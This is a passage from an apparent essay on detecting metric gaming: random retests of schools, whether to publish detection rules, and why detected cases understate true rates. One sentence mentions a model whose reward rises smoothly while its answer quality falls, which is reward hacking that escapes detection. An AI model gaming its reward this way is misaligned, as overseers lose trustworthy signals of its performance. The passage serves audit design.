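Random retests are difficult to plan for, even when everyone knows the policy. If a district retests 10% of its schools each year, a school that cheats for five years has a 41% chance of being retested at least once. If retested in the fifth year, the slow cheat in the earlier example would have to explain a drop of about 25 points. Retests are less useful against a company that has cancelled its advertising, because the extra profit is real.

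Gamers also cannot prepare for tests that do not exist yet. Jacob and Levitt analysed answers that pupils had given up to nine years earlier, and other researchers can likewise return to stored exam answers, accounts or training logs. This may deter some gaming, but it cannot undo harm already done. An honest teacher may also struggle to explain results from ten years ago.

### Whether to publish detection rules

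Cao and colleagues found that companies changed their wording after the list appeared, which supports keeping some rules secret. But the researchers also point out that people have a reason to manipulate any rule they can observe or reconstruct, so secrecy may only delay masking. Large companies with expensive advisers would probably be the first to work out a secret rule.

Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. Walker and Gow could expose the error in Bao and colleagues' fraud model because they had the code. Some adaptation is welcome. For example, companies with more machine readers made their tables and numbers easier for software to extract, which they could do without making their results look better.

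A reasonable compromise is to publish the types of signal, the baseline and the error rates, but not the exact cutoff or the cases chosen for retesting. Anyone facing a penalty should see all the evidence in their case, including the cutoff. Over time these disclosures would reveal the rule, so investigators would need to revise it or rely more on random retests, which work without secrecy. Withholding a cutoff is easier to justify when a flag leads only to a closer look than when it leads directly to punishment.

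### Why detected cases do not give the true rate

If investigators correctly clear every honest case, then

share of cases found to be gamed = base rate × share of gamed cases detected

Suppose investigators find gaming in 2% of schools. The true rate is 4% if they detect half of the schools that game, and 20% if they detect a tenth. The 2% figure is consistent with either rate, and masking makes the detection rate especially hard to know.

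A fall in detected cases is equally ambiguous. If the figure drops from 2% to 1% after a test becomes widely known, gaming may have halved, or half of the gamers the test used to catch may have learned to avoid it. Cohen and colleagues similarly warn that when managers use one method of manipulating profits less, they may only have switched to another. Gaming can also escape detection when nothing is done to hide it, for example when a model's reward rises smoothly while the quality of its answers falls.

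A random sample gives a better estimate because the choice of cases does not depend on any signal. If a district retests 200 randomly chosen classes and scores in 12 of them fall far more than honest classes' scores normally do, the estimated rate of gaming is 6%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3% to 10%. This estimate leaves out gaming that a retest cannot reveal, such as when pupils have memorised a leaked question paper and the retest uses the same questions.
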